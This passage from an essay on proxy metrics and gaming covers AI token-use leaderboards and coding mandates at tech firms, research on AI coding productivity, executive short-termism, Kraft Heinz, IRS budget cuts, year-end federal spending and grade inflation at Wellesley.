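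It is also unclear what Meta's employees stood to gain. The company had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a core expectation in 2026, and in January it changed its reviews to offer the highest performers bonuses of around 200 per cent. Impact is not the same as token use, and the leaderboard was a colleague's own project, but ambitious engineers might still have guessed that their managers would look at it. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, had said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was "5x to 10x more productive".

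The board came down two days after The Information, a technology news site, revealed it. A notice said this was because its data had been shared outside the company. Gergely writes that Meta shut it down after a backlash, but Meta told Munis that the employee chose to take it down and that the company had not asked for this. Meta also had a separate, official dashboard of token use for software engineers.

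Amazon set a target for more than 80 per cent of its developers to use AI tools each week, and it tracked token use on internal leaderboards. A developer could presumably meet the weekly target with a single prompt, so the leaderboards gave people a reason to use more. HCAMag's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it*, which relays a Financial Times report, quotes an employee describing "so much pressure to use these tools". The employee said some colleagues were using MeshClaw, Amazon's in-house tool for creating software agents, simply to maximise their token use.

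Amazon said that it would not use token statistics in performance evaluations. Another employee was unconvinced, saying, "Managers are looking at it." Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, finds it unclear whether high token use earned anyone much more than "brownie points". But employees respond to the reward they expect, and a promise to ignore a number is hard to believe when managers can see it. Amazon had at first let all staff see the statistics for whole teams, and later restricted them to each employee and their manager. That ends the public contest, but managers can still see how much each employee uses.

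The clearest admission comes from a software engineer new to Microsoft, who told Gergely that they did not want to look like someone who "uses too little AI". The engineer asked the AI questions that the documentation already answered, although getting the answers this way was ten times slower. They also had it build prototypes of features that nobody intended to finish, and gave it tasks that would have been faster by hand. This case meets all four parts of the test on a small scale: the engineer feared losing the job, changed how they worked, raised the count and got less done. Microsoft said that it had no formal review of an employee's AI usage.

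An engineer at Salesforce described a widget that showed each developer's spending against a minimum, recently $100 on one tool and $70 on another. Developers could also look up what their colleagues spent, and many aimed for slightly more than the average. If everyone does this, the average keeps rising even if nobody wants to spend the most.

### Was adoption the goal?

A leaderboard that produces a lot of pointless use may still have succeeded if its purpose was to get people to try the tools. Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that the reports from Amazon did not sound healthy, because people who are told they will succeed by using more of a resource will use more of it. But he also thought that people are rigid in how they work, and that most won't try something new without an incentive.

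Shopify seems to have managed this. In 2025 it built what Gergely believes was the first token leaderboard, when the tools were weaker and many developers did not yet use them habitually. Farhan Thawar, its head of engineering, talked to the heaviest users to find out what they were building, so pointless use risked an embarrassing conversation. The company later renamed the leaderboard a "usage dashboard" to discourage competition, and it cuts off anyone whose spending suddenly jumps until they confirm it was deliberate. The evidence that this worked comes from the man in charge of it, but the design is sensible because it rewards people for starting to use the tools and has a person check heavy use.

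An engineer at Meta suspected that the company had a different motive and wanted the tokens themselves, because heavy use of AI leaves records of real work that Meta could use to train its next coding model. This is a guess, and it fits poorly with the fact that an employee made the board on his or her own initiative. But it illustrates Boettger and Greer's warning that an outsider may mistake the principal's goal.

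Encouraging adoption justifies the leaderboards only up to a point. Once a developer has tried the tools and knows when they help, using more tokens does not increase adoption. To judge whether the push succeeded, a firm would have to measure how much developers used the tools after it removed the leaderboard, and whether they finished more work.

### A mandate to double pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar case at a mid-sized software firm with several hundred engineers and no limit on spending for AI tools. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. A *pull request* is a batch of changes that a developer submits for colleagues to review, and merging it adds the changes to the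 main code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| Measure | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share of pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
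| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Spending on Claude Code per developer per month (from July 2025) | $42 | $856 |

The firm reached its target in the tenth month. To find out why, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among developers whose use had not changed. Everyone faced the same target, so the subtraction removes any reaction they all shared. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer began using AI, and kept rising with use. By April 2026 the two effects together had raised output to about 1.46 times its earlier level. Output barely changed at the date of the mandate.

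The researchers acknowledge that their results depend heavily on method. Their simplest estimate of the average effect of adoption is 42 per cent. When they compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, it falls to 14 or 18 per cent, and neither figure is statistically significant by the usual standard. Developers also chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and productive developers may use more AI because they have more work to do.

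They also looked for signs that developers had gamed the target. The obvious method is to split one pull request into several, but the typical request got larger. Pull requests for new features and bug fixes grew faster than the total, so trivial maintenance is unlikely to explain the increase. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of it. I would put the least weight on size, partly because AI makes it easy to add lines, and a request with 61 lines need not accomplish more than one with 35. The researchers concede that none of their checks measures what the added code achieves, and that they can't tell whether the extra fixes repair old faults or new ones from AI.

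The figures on quality do not show a clear decline. The share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written request was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. He and colleagues also call the merge rate essentially flat, which is a little generous, since the share of requests that went unmerged rose from 9 to 15 per cent.

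These signs are weaker than they look because the checks changed. A merge rate of 85 per cent means less when a third of pull requests reach the main code without human review. Changes are reversed only after somebody notices a fault, and reversals per developer did increase, though more slowly than pull requests overall. Outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain would not appear in any of these figures. The researchers conclude that they can rule out a sudden drop in quality but not a slow one.

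Code review resembles the unmeasured task in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, because the target rewards the author of a pull request but not the reviewer. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Reviewers did not abandon the task, and the typical reviewer still commented on about three requests a month but approved twice as many as before without comment. This looks more like a shortage of time than an attempt to raise a count, and it might have happened with the same tools and no target.

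Between July 2025 and April 2026, spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. A manager who judged the programme by tokens would have thought it more than ten times as successful as a manager who counted pull requests would have. But in April 2026 the spending was still only about $19 per pull request, which is small compared with the cost of an engineer's time, so heavy token use is not in itself a sign of waste.

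Studies of open-source projects, where no employer sets a target, give some idea of the tools' own effects. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, found that in projects new to AI tools, coding agents raised the number of lines added by 77 per cent, code complexity by 35 per cent and warnings from an automatic code checker by 18 per cent. In projects that already used AI, the agents brought no clear gain in lines but a similar rise in complexity. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found no broad deterioration in quality after projects adopted AI. Bug fixes made up a larger share of the work, but mainly because total work had fallen. The two studies measure quality differently, so they may both be right. A firm that sees more complex code after setting a target cannot assume that the target caused it.

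### From code to releases and users

A pull request is still some distance from software that anyone uses. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where many programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. For developers who adopted every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the estimated increases were:

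| Measure | Output after adoption, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every step towards the user. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or deciding what belongs in a release. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and the human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

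(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly the stage depends on what it receives from the one before, and σ is how easily that material can replace human effort. The estimate of σ is 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3 and means that the two are very poor substitutes. If θ is one half and human effort stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 per cent. The model assumes that developers don't move their time to the stage where it is scarce. They probably would to some extent, so the limit may be less strict in practice.

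Even if nobody cheated, a firm that rewarded lines of code would see seventeen times as many lines but only 1.3 times as many releases. Lines of code no longer track the firm's goal as they once did because they now take far less work to produce. Gaming would inflate the count further, and the same tools make that easier than it was for Hall's colleagues, who had to write their useless functions themselves.

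Demirer and colleagues then looked at four software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new applications rose from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store but hardly at all on SourceForge, an older site for downloading programs. Total use of new applications in their first three months, estimated from ratings or downloads, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share failed to find even a modest audience. This may be because the new applications are poor or because users need time to discover them, and the data can't show which.

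These results have limits. A release is also a count, and one release can contain far more than another. The marketplaces also leave out software that firms write for their own use or sell to other businesses, as the company with the twofold mandate does, so a program that saves fifty accountants an hour a day would not appear in the data. Still, the results show that estimates of how productive AI has made programmers depend heavily on which stage one counts.

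### The share of code that AI writes

Technology companies also like to report the share of their code that AI has written. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) gives two examples. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a figure of "70, 80, 90 percent" in September 2025. In the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent.

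The percentage of code written by AI is one line count divided by another, so it is still a crude measure. Suppose that people solve half of a firm's problems in forty lines each and AI solves the other half in two hundred lines each. AI has then written 83 per cent of the code but solved only half the problems. If AI learned to write as concisely as the people, its share would drop to 50 per cent, and the firm would appear to be falling behind. The percentage also leaves out deleted lines, which have no author, so it would not count Atkinson's work in removing code.

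The share of code written by AI can also be high while output barely changes. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* cites an estimate that by the end of 2024 AI wrote 29 to 30 per cent of the Python functions from contributors in the United States. In the same research, adopting AI was associated with a 3.6 per cent rise in the amount of code they contributed each quarter. So most of what AI wrote seems to have replaced code that people would have written anyway. That may have saved them a good deal of time, but the share doesn't measure how much.

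The percentage of code written by AI is merely a poor measure as long as a company only announces it to the public. At Microsoft, however, internal dashboards track it alongside tokens, according to the engineer who spoke to Gergely. An employee who worries about the percentage can raise it by asking the AI for a longer answer, or by giving an agent a small repair that would have taken a minute to type.

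## Budget cuts that lower later returns

Budget cuts are harder to judge than padded code, because a reviewer can see the padding but not what the money would have bought. Suppose a company pays a plant manager 5 per cent of everything she saves, and she cancels $1 million of maintenance that would have brought in $1.5 million next year. She gains $50,000, but the company gives up $1.5 million to save $1 million, so it loses $500,000 plus her bonus.

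She would have earned the same $50,000 whether the maintenance was worth nothing or $10 million. The scheme pays her as much for cutting something valuable as for cutting waste, so she will probably start with whatever is easiest to cut. A share of profit, unlike a share of savings, would make her bear part of the loss if she stayed long enough, which is why the time horizon matters in the economic models.

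When a manager cancels maintenance, the budget shows the saving, but the accounts don't identify the resulting loss. If a machine breaks down the next year, people may blame its age, a careless operator or bad luck. Tracing the breakdown to the cut requires an estimate of what would have happened with the maintenance, and the manager who cancelled it knows the most about that.

The research below mostly concerns a related incentive, the pressure on executives to report high earnings or support a share price. The temptation is similar because a dollar not spent on maintenance usually adds a dollar to this year's profit before tax. But executives can also raise earnings by selling more, and those who own shares may lose money if investors notice the damage, whereas a bonus for cutting costs rewards only the cuts and carries no such risk.

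### What finance executives say they would do

In the best-known survey, reported in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) asked finance executives what their company might do, within the accounting rules, if earnings looked likely to miss the target near the end of a quarter. Among executives of public companies, 79.9 per cent agreed that their company might reduce discretionary spending, "e.g. R&D, advertising, maintenance", and 11.2 per cent disagreed. A smaller majority, 55.3 per cent, agreed that it might delay a new project even if this meant a small sacrifice in value. Only 7.9 per cent said it might change accounting assumptions, such as those for pensions.

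The 55.3 per cent figure is better evidence of harm than the larger one, which people quote more often, because the question about delay specified a loss of value. The question about spending covered research, advertising and maintenance together, so nobody can tell which of them an executive had in mind, and some of the spending may have been wasteful. Both questions were about what the company *might* do, which is easier to agree to than what it would do.

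The survey also contained a more precise test. A project offers a 16 per cent return to a company whose capital costs 12 per cent, with no unusual risk, so it is worth doing. It would reduce this quarter's earnings by 10 cents a share, and stock analysts expect $1.90. The executives gave the chance that their company would go ahead:

| Earnings per share without the project | Earnings per share with it | Average chance of going ahead |
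|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $1.90 | 80% |
| $1.90 | $1.80 | 59% |
| $1.80 | $1.70 | 55% |
| $1.40 | $1.30 | 52% |

The project is the same in every row. In the top row, the company can do it and still meet the forecast. In the next row, doing the project causes the miss, and the chance of going ahead is 21 points lower. Taking another 10 cents off the starting figure lowers that chance by only 4 more points. So most of the 21-point drop seems to come from the target, and a smaller part from a general reluctance to invest when earnings are weak.

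The bottom row is odd, as Graham and colleagues admit. The company will miss the target by at least 50 cents whatever it does, so a manager who cared only about reaching it would have no reason to refuse a good project. Perhaps executives dislike any further fall in earnings, or assume that a company doing so badly is short of cash.

Another figure from the survey is often misquoted. Graham and colleagues found that 78 per cent of executives would give up some economic value for smooth earnings, meaning earnings that vary little from one period to the next. *Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?*, a study of research cuts, wrongly cites the 78 per cent as the share who would forgo a valuable project to avoid missing a target.

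The sample was large for a study of senior executives, but the overall response rate was only 10.4 per cent. Graham and colleagues emailed 3,174 members of a financial executives' organisation and got 267 replies, then collected 134 more on paper at a conference in New York in November 2003. The main results are based on 312 public companies. Graham and colleagues also interviewed 20 executives. They acknowledge that executives' beliefs may not match their actions and that executives may repeat what they learned at business school. But few people would falsely claim to be willing to destroy value, so the true share of executives who are willing could be higher than in the survey.

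Enron and WorldCom had recently collapsed in accounting scandals, so executives had good reason to avoid anything that looked like creative accounting, or at least to say they did. One executive pointed out that auditors can second-guess a company's accounting but cannot easily challenge a decision made in the ordinary course of business. A company that cancels a research project still reports an accurate earnings figure, just as padded code still gives a correct line count.

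Bonuses were low on the executives' list of reasons to meet targets. Most mentioned the share price (82.2 per cent) and the management team's reputation (77.4 per cent), and one said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job." Only 40.1 per cent agreed that meeting targets helped employees to earn bonuses, and 30.3 per cent disagreed. Several explained that the bonus target was higher than the analysts' forecast, so meeting the forecast did not guarantee a payment.

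The survey's 46 private companies have no public share price to protect, yet they answered much as the public companies did. Of those that answered, 86 per cent might cut discretionary spending and 59 per cent might delay a valuable project. They gave different reasons, with 63 per cent mentioning bonuses and 70 per cent mentioning loan agreements that set minimum financial results. The group is small, but its answers suggest that the stock market is only one of several pressures that lead to such cuts.

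Most executives thought that sacrificing a little value did less harm than missing an earnings target. Investors may treat even a small miss as a sign of hidden trouble. If the share price would then fall far enough to make borrowing more expensive or unsettle customers, the sacrifice might be right for the company as well as for the executive. The survey cannot show how often that is the case.

Newer surveys have similar findings but are no more conclusive. Graham, Grennan and colleagues (2022), in *Corporate culture*, surveyed 1,348 North American executives. According to a summary of the work, *Corporate Culture* (2020), 41 per cent would choose the less valuable of two otherwise identical five-year projects if it favoured short-term profit. However, most of the responses had been collected by October 2015, when Graham, Harvey and colleagues (2015) reported results from 933 of the executives.

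The accounting and consulting firm EY commissioned a later survey of 1,000 senior finance executives. *CFOs need to make bolder change to deliver lasting transformation* (2023) reports that half were meeting short-term earnings targets by cutting areas they also considered long-term priorities. The executives were describing actual conduct, which is an advantage over answers to a hypothetical question. But a company can reasonably cut spending on a priority that is overfunded, and EY sells advice on balancing short-term and long-term goals.

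### Shares about to vest

A board that sees few good investments ahead may both spend less and choose a short-term pay plan, so low spending and short-term pay can occur together even if the pay has no effect on spending. Researchers therefore need a change in the incentive that is unrelated to the company's current prospects.

Paying chief executives in shares and options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, can lead them to cut research spending. Executives usually have to wait some years for an award to *vest* before they can sell the shares or use the options. They tend to sell when awards vest, so the share price in that quarter matters to them more than usual. Research spending lowers reported earnings at once, while its benefits come later and are hard for outsiders to see. An early version of *Equity Vesting and Managerial Myopia* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2013) found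 that companies spent less on research when more of the chief executive's equity vested in the same year. The association remained when advertising and capital spending were added.

The published study, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2018), uses the amount of equity *scheduled* to vest in each quarter. The board set that schedule several years earlier, so it is unlikely to reflect what the company now expects to earn from a new factory. When the scheduled amount was one standard deviation (a common measure of typical variation) higher, growth in investment, defined as research plus net capital spending, was lower by 0.2 per cent of the company's assets at an annual rate. That fall is 11 per cent of the average investment ratio.

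For a company with $1 billion of assets, that would be about $2 million a year. The same increase in vesting was associated with about $140,000 more in share sales by the average chief executive during the quarter. Even if the cut raised the share price by 5 per cent, she would make only $7,000 more on those additional sales. She may sell other shares too, or care about the price for other reasons, but it seems that a modest personal gain can accompany a much larger change in a company's spending. The plant manager's 5 per cent is disproportionate in the same way.

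Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, used an accounting change as a natural experiment. The new rule, FAS 123-R, required American companies to deduct the cost of employee stock options from their income. Hundreds of companies avoided part of the charge by letting options vest early, before the rule applied to them. As a side effect, their executives could cash in sooner, so they had more to gain from a high short-term share price.

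The companies chose whether to accelerate their options, so comparing those that did with those that didn't would prove little. But the rule took effect at different times, depending on when each company's financial year ended, and Ladika and Sautner argue that this made the timing almost random. After acceleration, chief executives cut investment and reported higher short-term earnings. The main doubt is whether the timing was close enough to random, since companies in the same trade often end their financial years in the same month, as many retailers do after Christmas.

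The two designs have different weaknesses, so their agreement strengthens the evidence. Both give good reason to think that an incentive to care about the near-term share price reduces investment. They give weaker evidence that the lower investment hurt the company. *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019) says that this is difficult to show, even when researchers know that pay caused the cut. The cut might be a good one, for example if a stronger interest in the share price leads an executive to close an unpromising laboratory that she had lacked the energy to close before.

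### Can investors see through it?

The economist Steven Kaplan doubts that short-termism has done much damage. In Kaplan (2017), *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?*, he points out that critics have accused American companies of it for at least thirty-five years. If they had been right, profits would have suffered by now, but Kaplan (2018) finds no such erosion of profitability. According to an article from Chicago Booth, he argues that decades of rising profits are consistent with the criticism only if companies became short-sighted very recently, yet the criticism dates from at least the early 1980s.

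Kaplan also looks for evidence in the returns of private investors. If public companies passed up valuable long-term projects, venture capitalists, who back young companies for years before selling, should have been able to buy into them cheaply and earn exceptional returns. Private equity firms, which buy whole companies, should have profited by restoring the neglected investment. Kaplan finds little long-term evidence of either. *Are US Firms and Markets Becoming more short term oriented* adds that American companies' research spending was at a record high and that investors were paying historically high prices for each dollar of earnings, which they would be unlikely to do if they thought the companies were sacrificing future profits.

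Kaplan's figures are strong evidence against the claim that quarterly targets have seriously weakened American business. They are weaker evidence against the vesting studies, because the effect those studies measure is small and varies from quarter to quarter. Companies could trim investment a little whenever a large award vests, for decades, while total profits and total research spending rose for other reasons. The dispute is partly over how companies would have done with different incentives, which Kaplan's figures don't measure.

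*Do Capital Markets Punish Managerial Myopia?* tries to separate short-sighted cuts in research from ordinary ones, and finds that investors mark down a company's shares for the short-sighted ones. Managers still make these cuts. The study suggests that pay may be the reason, especially pay based on earnings, because a manager with an earnings bonus can gain from a cut even when shareholders lose.

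Managers may also cut useful spending when investors know about it, as the economist Jeremy Stein described in a 1989 model. If investors believe that every company adds 10 cents to its reported earnings this way, they subtract 10 cents from whatever it reports. A company that refuses to cut then looks 10 cents worse than it is. Each manager therefore cuts, and the investors' estimates are correct, but the companies still lose the value of the spending. Several executives in the 2005 survey described much the same situation when they said that "you have to start with the premise that every company manages earnings."

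A bonus for cutting costs isn't subject to even the imperfect check that investors provide. A single plant has no share price of its own that would fall when its manager neglects the machines.

### Kraft Heinz

The food company Kraft Heinz is the usual example of cost-cutting taken too far. The investment firm 3G Capital and Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway created it in 2015 by merging Kraft with Heinz, and promised $1.5 billion of annual savings by the end of 2017. The company used *zero-based budgeting*, in which managers justify every expense each year instead of adjusting last year's figure. In February 2019 it wrote down the value of its brands and other assets by $15.4 billion and cut its dividend by more than a third. Critics said it had spent too little on advertising and new products for its brands.

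Senior managers' annual bonuses depended partly on a measure of operating profit. Cost cuts raise that measure, but so does anything else that improves profit, so the reward for cutting was less direct than the plant manager's share of savings. Spending did fall, and the proxy improved, with the company's profit margins for a time among the highest in its industry.

Some of the reported savings were false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said in 2021 that procurement staff had recorded supplier discounts too early and kept misleading contracts to support them. The company had already corrected $208 million of savings from nearly 300 transactions. The SEC also accused a former chief operating officer of pressing the procurement division for unrealistic savings. The company paid $62 million to settle, without admitting or denying the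 findings. The case is good evidence that staff falsified savings under pressure, but the false entries were only a small fraction of the savings the company claimed, and they provide little evidence about whether real cuts damaged the brands.

The write-down is poor evidence that the budget cuts did damage. The company no longer expected its brands to earn enough to justify their value in its books, and that value depended on the price paid in 2015. Buffett said soon after the write-down that Berkshire had overpaid for Kraft. Shoppers were also turning away from processed cheese and packaged meat, which would have hurt the company under any budget. Defenders of zero-based budgeting can also fairly argue that an expense nobody can justify should probably be cut.

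Later events have not settled whether the cuts harmed the brands. The company took a further charge of $9.3 billion in 2025 and announced that it would split in two. In February 2026 a new chief executive paused the split and promised $600 million for marketing, sales and product development, which suggests he thought the company had been spending too little on them. But the brands had continued to lose ground long after the most aggressive cuts, so either the harm was slow to repair or much of the decline had another cause. The case meets the first three parts of the test, but the harm, though plausible, has not been measured. A convincing estimate would compare Kraft's brands with similar ones whose owners kept spending.

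### Cutting the tax collector's budget

The loss from a budget cut is easier to estimate when the department brings in money. The Internal Revenue Service collects American federal taxes, and part of its budget pays for audits and for pursuing unpaid bills. In 2023 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a proposal to take $14.3 billion from the agency would reduce government revenue by $26.8 billion over ten years, or about $1.90 for each dollar saved. For a larger proposal that year, to withdraw about $71 billion, it estimated a loss of $186 billion, or $2.60 per dollar.

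Academic estimates for audits alone are higher. Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) found in *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* that an extra dollar spent auditing people in the top tenth by income brings in more than $12, and an extra dollar spent on the lower half brings in about $5. Much of this comes in later years, because people report more income after being audited. These figures do not contradict the budget office's, which estimated the effect of a cut spread over many kinds of work and a limited number of years. Together they imply that the damage from a cut depends heavily on which work loses funding.

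The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, reported in June 2025 that the agency's workforce had shrunk by about a quarter since January, from roughly 102,000 to 76,000. Congress also cut the agency's regular funding for 2026 from $12.3 billion to about $11.2 billion. Tax receipts in 2025 and 2026 are not a useful measure of the harm, because an audit can take years and its effect on taxpayers' honesty can take even longer to appear. Receipts also depend on wages, share prices and changes in tax law.

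The IRS cuts are a weaker example of a perverse incentive than Kraft Heinz, where the link between reward and cuts is fairly strong. No official received a percentage of the savings. The Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending, published a running total of the savings it claimed, so the people responsible could earn political credit for a larger number. The total counted avoided spending but did not subtract uncollected taxes. This gave them some incentive to cut the IRS, but many supporters wanted a smaller IRS anyway and might have cut it just as deeply without a published total.

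It is also unclear whether the goal suffered, because the parties disagree about what the goal is. If it was to reduce the deficit, the estimates suggest that cutting enforcement works against it. Supporters of the cuts also want to spare taxpayers intrusive audits, and any extra tax collected is money that taxpayers no longer have. They also argue that better software can replace many of the staff. That may prove true for processing forms, and perhaps for choosing whom to audit, but the cuts were made before anyone had shown it. These aims may be an example of the contradictory goals that Boettger and Greer described.

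### Money that expires in September

Budgets can also reward people for spending too much. Many public bodies lose whatever they haven't spent by the end of the year, and a manager who returns money may get a smaller budget the next year. She therefore has a reason to spend what she saved, to hide that she could manage with less. This is the ratchet from the economic models, applied to a budget instead of a sales target, with full spending as the proxy for need.

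Liebman and Mahoney (2017), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied purchases by the US federal government, whose financial year ends on 30 September. Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the weekly average for the rest of the year. This rush need not be wasteful, because a careful manager keeps some money back for emergencies and then has it left over. The rush is harmful if she spends that money on things worth less than they cost.

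To test this, they used quality ratings for 686 federal computer projects worth about $130 billion. Projects begun in the last week of the fiscal year had between 2.2 and 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. The ratings are officials' judgements, and a contract signed in a hurry may do badly because of the hurry, even if the agency needed the system. But the ratings are a separate measure of the goal, and stories about cost-cutting usually don't include one.

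The Department of Justice can carry some unspent money into the next year for computer projects, and Liebman and Mahoney found no similar year-end surge or drop in quality in its technology spending. This evidence is only suggestive, because the department may differ from the others in many ways. Liebman and Mahoney calculate from their model that letting agencies keep unspent money could make the same budgets worth up to 13 per cent more.

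## Grade inflation and the teachers who are rated by their students

At most American universities, students' ratings of their teachers count towards promotion, tenure and pay rises, which gives teachers a reason to mark generously. They also have a reason to use generous marks to attract students, because a university may shrink or close a department with low enrolment. Raising marks also takes much less work than improving lectures. Some of the harm falls on the colleague who teaches the same students the next year. Auditors have a similar reason to be lenient, because the firms they audit pay them.

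The average grade at American colleges and universities rose from about 2.4 in 1960 to about 3.0 in 2006, on the usual scale where an A is worth 4 points, a B 3 and a C 2, according to *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014). This is *grade inflation* only if students get higher grades for the same achievement. As averages approach the maximum of 4.0, grades also distinguish less well between the best students and the merely good ones, as Strathern said of the 2.1.

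### A model of grading and ratings

Kotchen and Love (2004), in *Grades, Course Evaluations, and Academic Incentives*, model the exchange between one professor and one student. The student divides his time between studying and other things he enjoys. His grade depends on how much he studies and on the average grade the professor chooses. The professor divides her time between preparing classes and doing research. She wants good ratings, a good research record and a student who studies.

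If a teacher raises the average grade, her students get part of what they wanted without working for it, so they study less. She raises it until any further gain in her ratings would not be worth the further loss of student effort. She also spends time preparing her classes until any further gain in ratings would not be worth the lost research.

Their worked example puts all the quantities on a scale from 0 to 1. Let α be the weight that the university places on ratings and β the weight it places on research, where the professor's own concern for the student's effort has a weight of 1. Then:

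- average grade = (α + β) ÷ (α + β + 1)
- teaching effort = (α + 1) ÷ (α + β + 1)
- study time = 1 ÷ (α + β + 1)

| Weight on ratings (α) | Weight on research (β) | Average grade | Teaching effort | Study time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

A university that triples the weight on ratings gets more teaching effort, but its students study 40 per cent less. In the example, the rating, which is the average grade plus teaching effort minus 1, rises from 0.33 to 0.60, and half of that increase comes from easier marking. Tripling the weight on research inflates grades by the same amount, because the professor uses higher grades to make up for the classes she no longer prepares.

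In the general version of the model, more emphasis on ratings can even reduce teaching effort. This happens if each further rise in grades does less harm to studying than the one before. The more lenient a teacher already is, the less she then loses by raising grades again, and she may raise them so much that she can spend less time on her classes and still improve her ratings. Kotchen and Love admit that this is an extreme case.

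The model is also an argument for fixing the average grade. If the university holds it at 0.67 and then triples the weight on ratings, the professor can improve her ratings only by teaching better. Her effort rises to 0.83, and the student's study time stays at 0.33.

As evidence, Kotchen and Love list average grades at 54 institutions in the late 1990s. Elite universities and colleges, which expect a lot of both teaching and research, are at the top, with Brown at 3.47 and Harvard at 3.40. I find this unconvincing because those institutions also admit the strongest students and would probably have high grades anyway. Georgia Tech, a highly ranked university with an average of only 2.82, looks like an exception. Kotchen and Love suggest this is because technical universities care more about research grants than about ratings. That may be true, but a model that can be made to fit exceptions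 so easily needs a harder test.

### Do higher grades raise ratings?

The model assumes that students give higher ratings to teachers who mark leniently. Surveys of the research find a correlation between grades and ratings, averaging about 0.31 in one survey that Kotchen and Love cite. But good teaching could also produce this correlation, since students who learn more deserve higher grades and may rate their teacher highly because they learned.

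Some studies find that, even within a single class, students who expect better grades give better ratings. This suggests that expected grades affect ratings, though a student who likes a subject will probably both do well in it and enjoy the course. A study at Duke University controlled for students' prior interest and found that the odds of a "good" or better rating were nearly twice as high among those expecting an A as among those expecting a B.

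A few researchers manipulated grades directly. In a 1983 experiment, one professor taught two sections of the same course and marked one of them more leniently. That section rated him 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale. Using the same professor for both sections controlled for teaching quality, but there were only two classes, and the students in one may simply have been friendlier.

### Wellesley's cap

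Wellesley, a selective women's college near Boston, provides a much larger test. From the autumn of 2004, the college capped the average grade at 3.33, or a B+, in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students. A professor with an unusually good class could write to the administration to explain a higher average. The college also reported each department's grades at faculty meetings, so colleagues could see which departments were ignoring the rule.

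The science, mathematics and economics departments already graded below the cap, but most of those in the humanities and the other social sciences had to lower their grades. Butcher and colleagues compared the change in those departments with the change in the others, using more than 100,000 grades from 1998 to 2008. They left out the year in which the faculty debated the policy, because grades had already begun to drop.

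Average grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the rest, and controlling for differences between individual students hardly changed the estimate. Before the cap, about 29 per cent of grades in these departments were straight As. The chance of getting one fell by 14 percentage points, and the chance of getting some kind of B rose by 17. Very low grades did not become more common, so professors don't seem to have offset the As they gave by failing other students. By 2006 the averages had risen slightly above the cap again.

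Students also moved to other courses. Enrolment in the courses under the cap fell by nearly a fifth relative to the others, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30 per cent. Advanced courses, which were exempt, showed no such fall at first, so a general loss of interest in these subjects probably doesn't explain it. The relative figures exaggerate how many students left, because someone who switches from sociology to economics takes one student from the affected group and adds one to the other, changing the gap by two. Most of the switching seems to have been between social sciences. Economics, the department of all three researchers, gained the most, while the humanities' share of majors stayed flat.

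Owen found a similar response by comparing students who performed equally well in introductory economics but received different letter grades. Receiving a grade one step higher, such as an A− instead of a B+, made a student about 2.6 percentage points more likely to take the next course. A department that wants more students therefore has some reason to grade leniently, even if nobody looks at its teachers' ratings.

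The cap on grades lowered the ratings of Wellesley's professors by 0.11 on a four-point scale, relative to departments that had no need to change their grading. The share of students who "strongly recommended" their professor fell by 5 points from about 61 per cent, and the share who did not recommend their professor rose from about 5 to just over 7 per cent. Nearly every student submits an evaluation, because the college delays the grades of those who don't, so the change can't be due to a few angry students choosing to respond.

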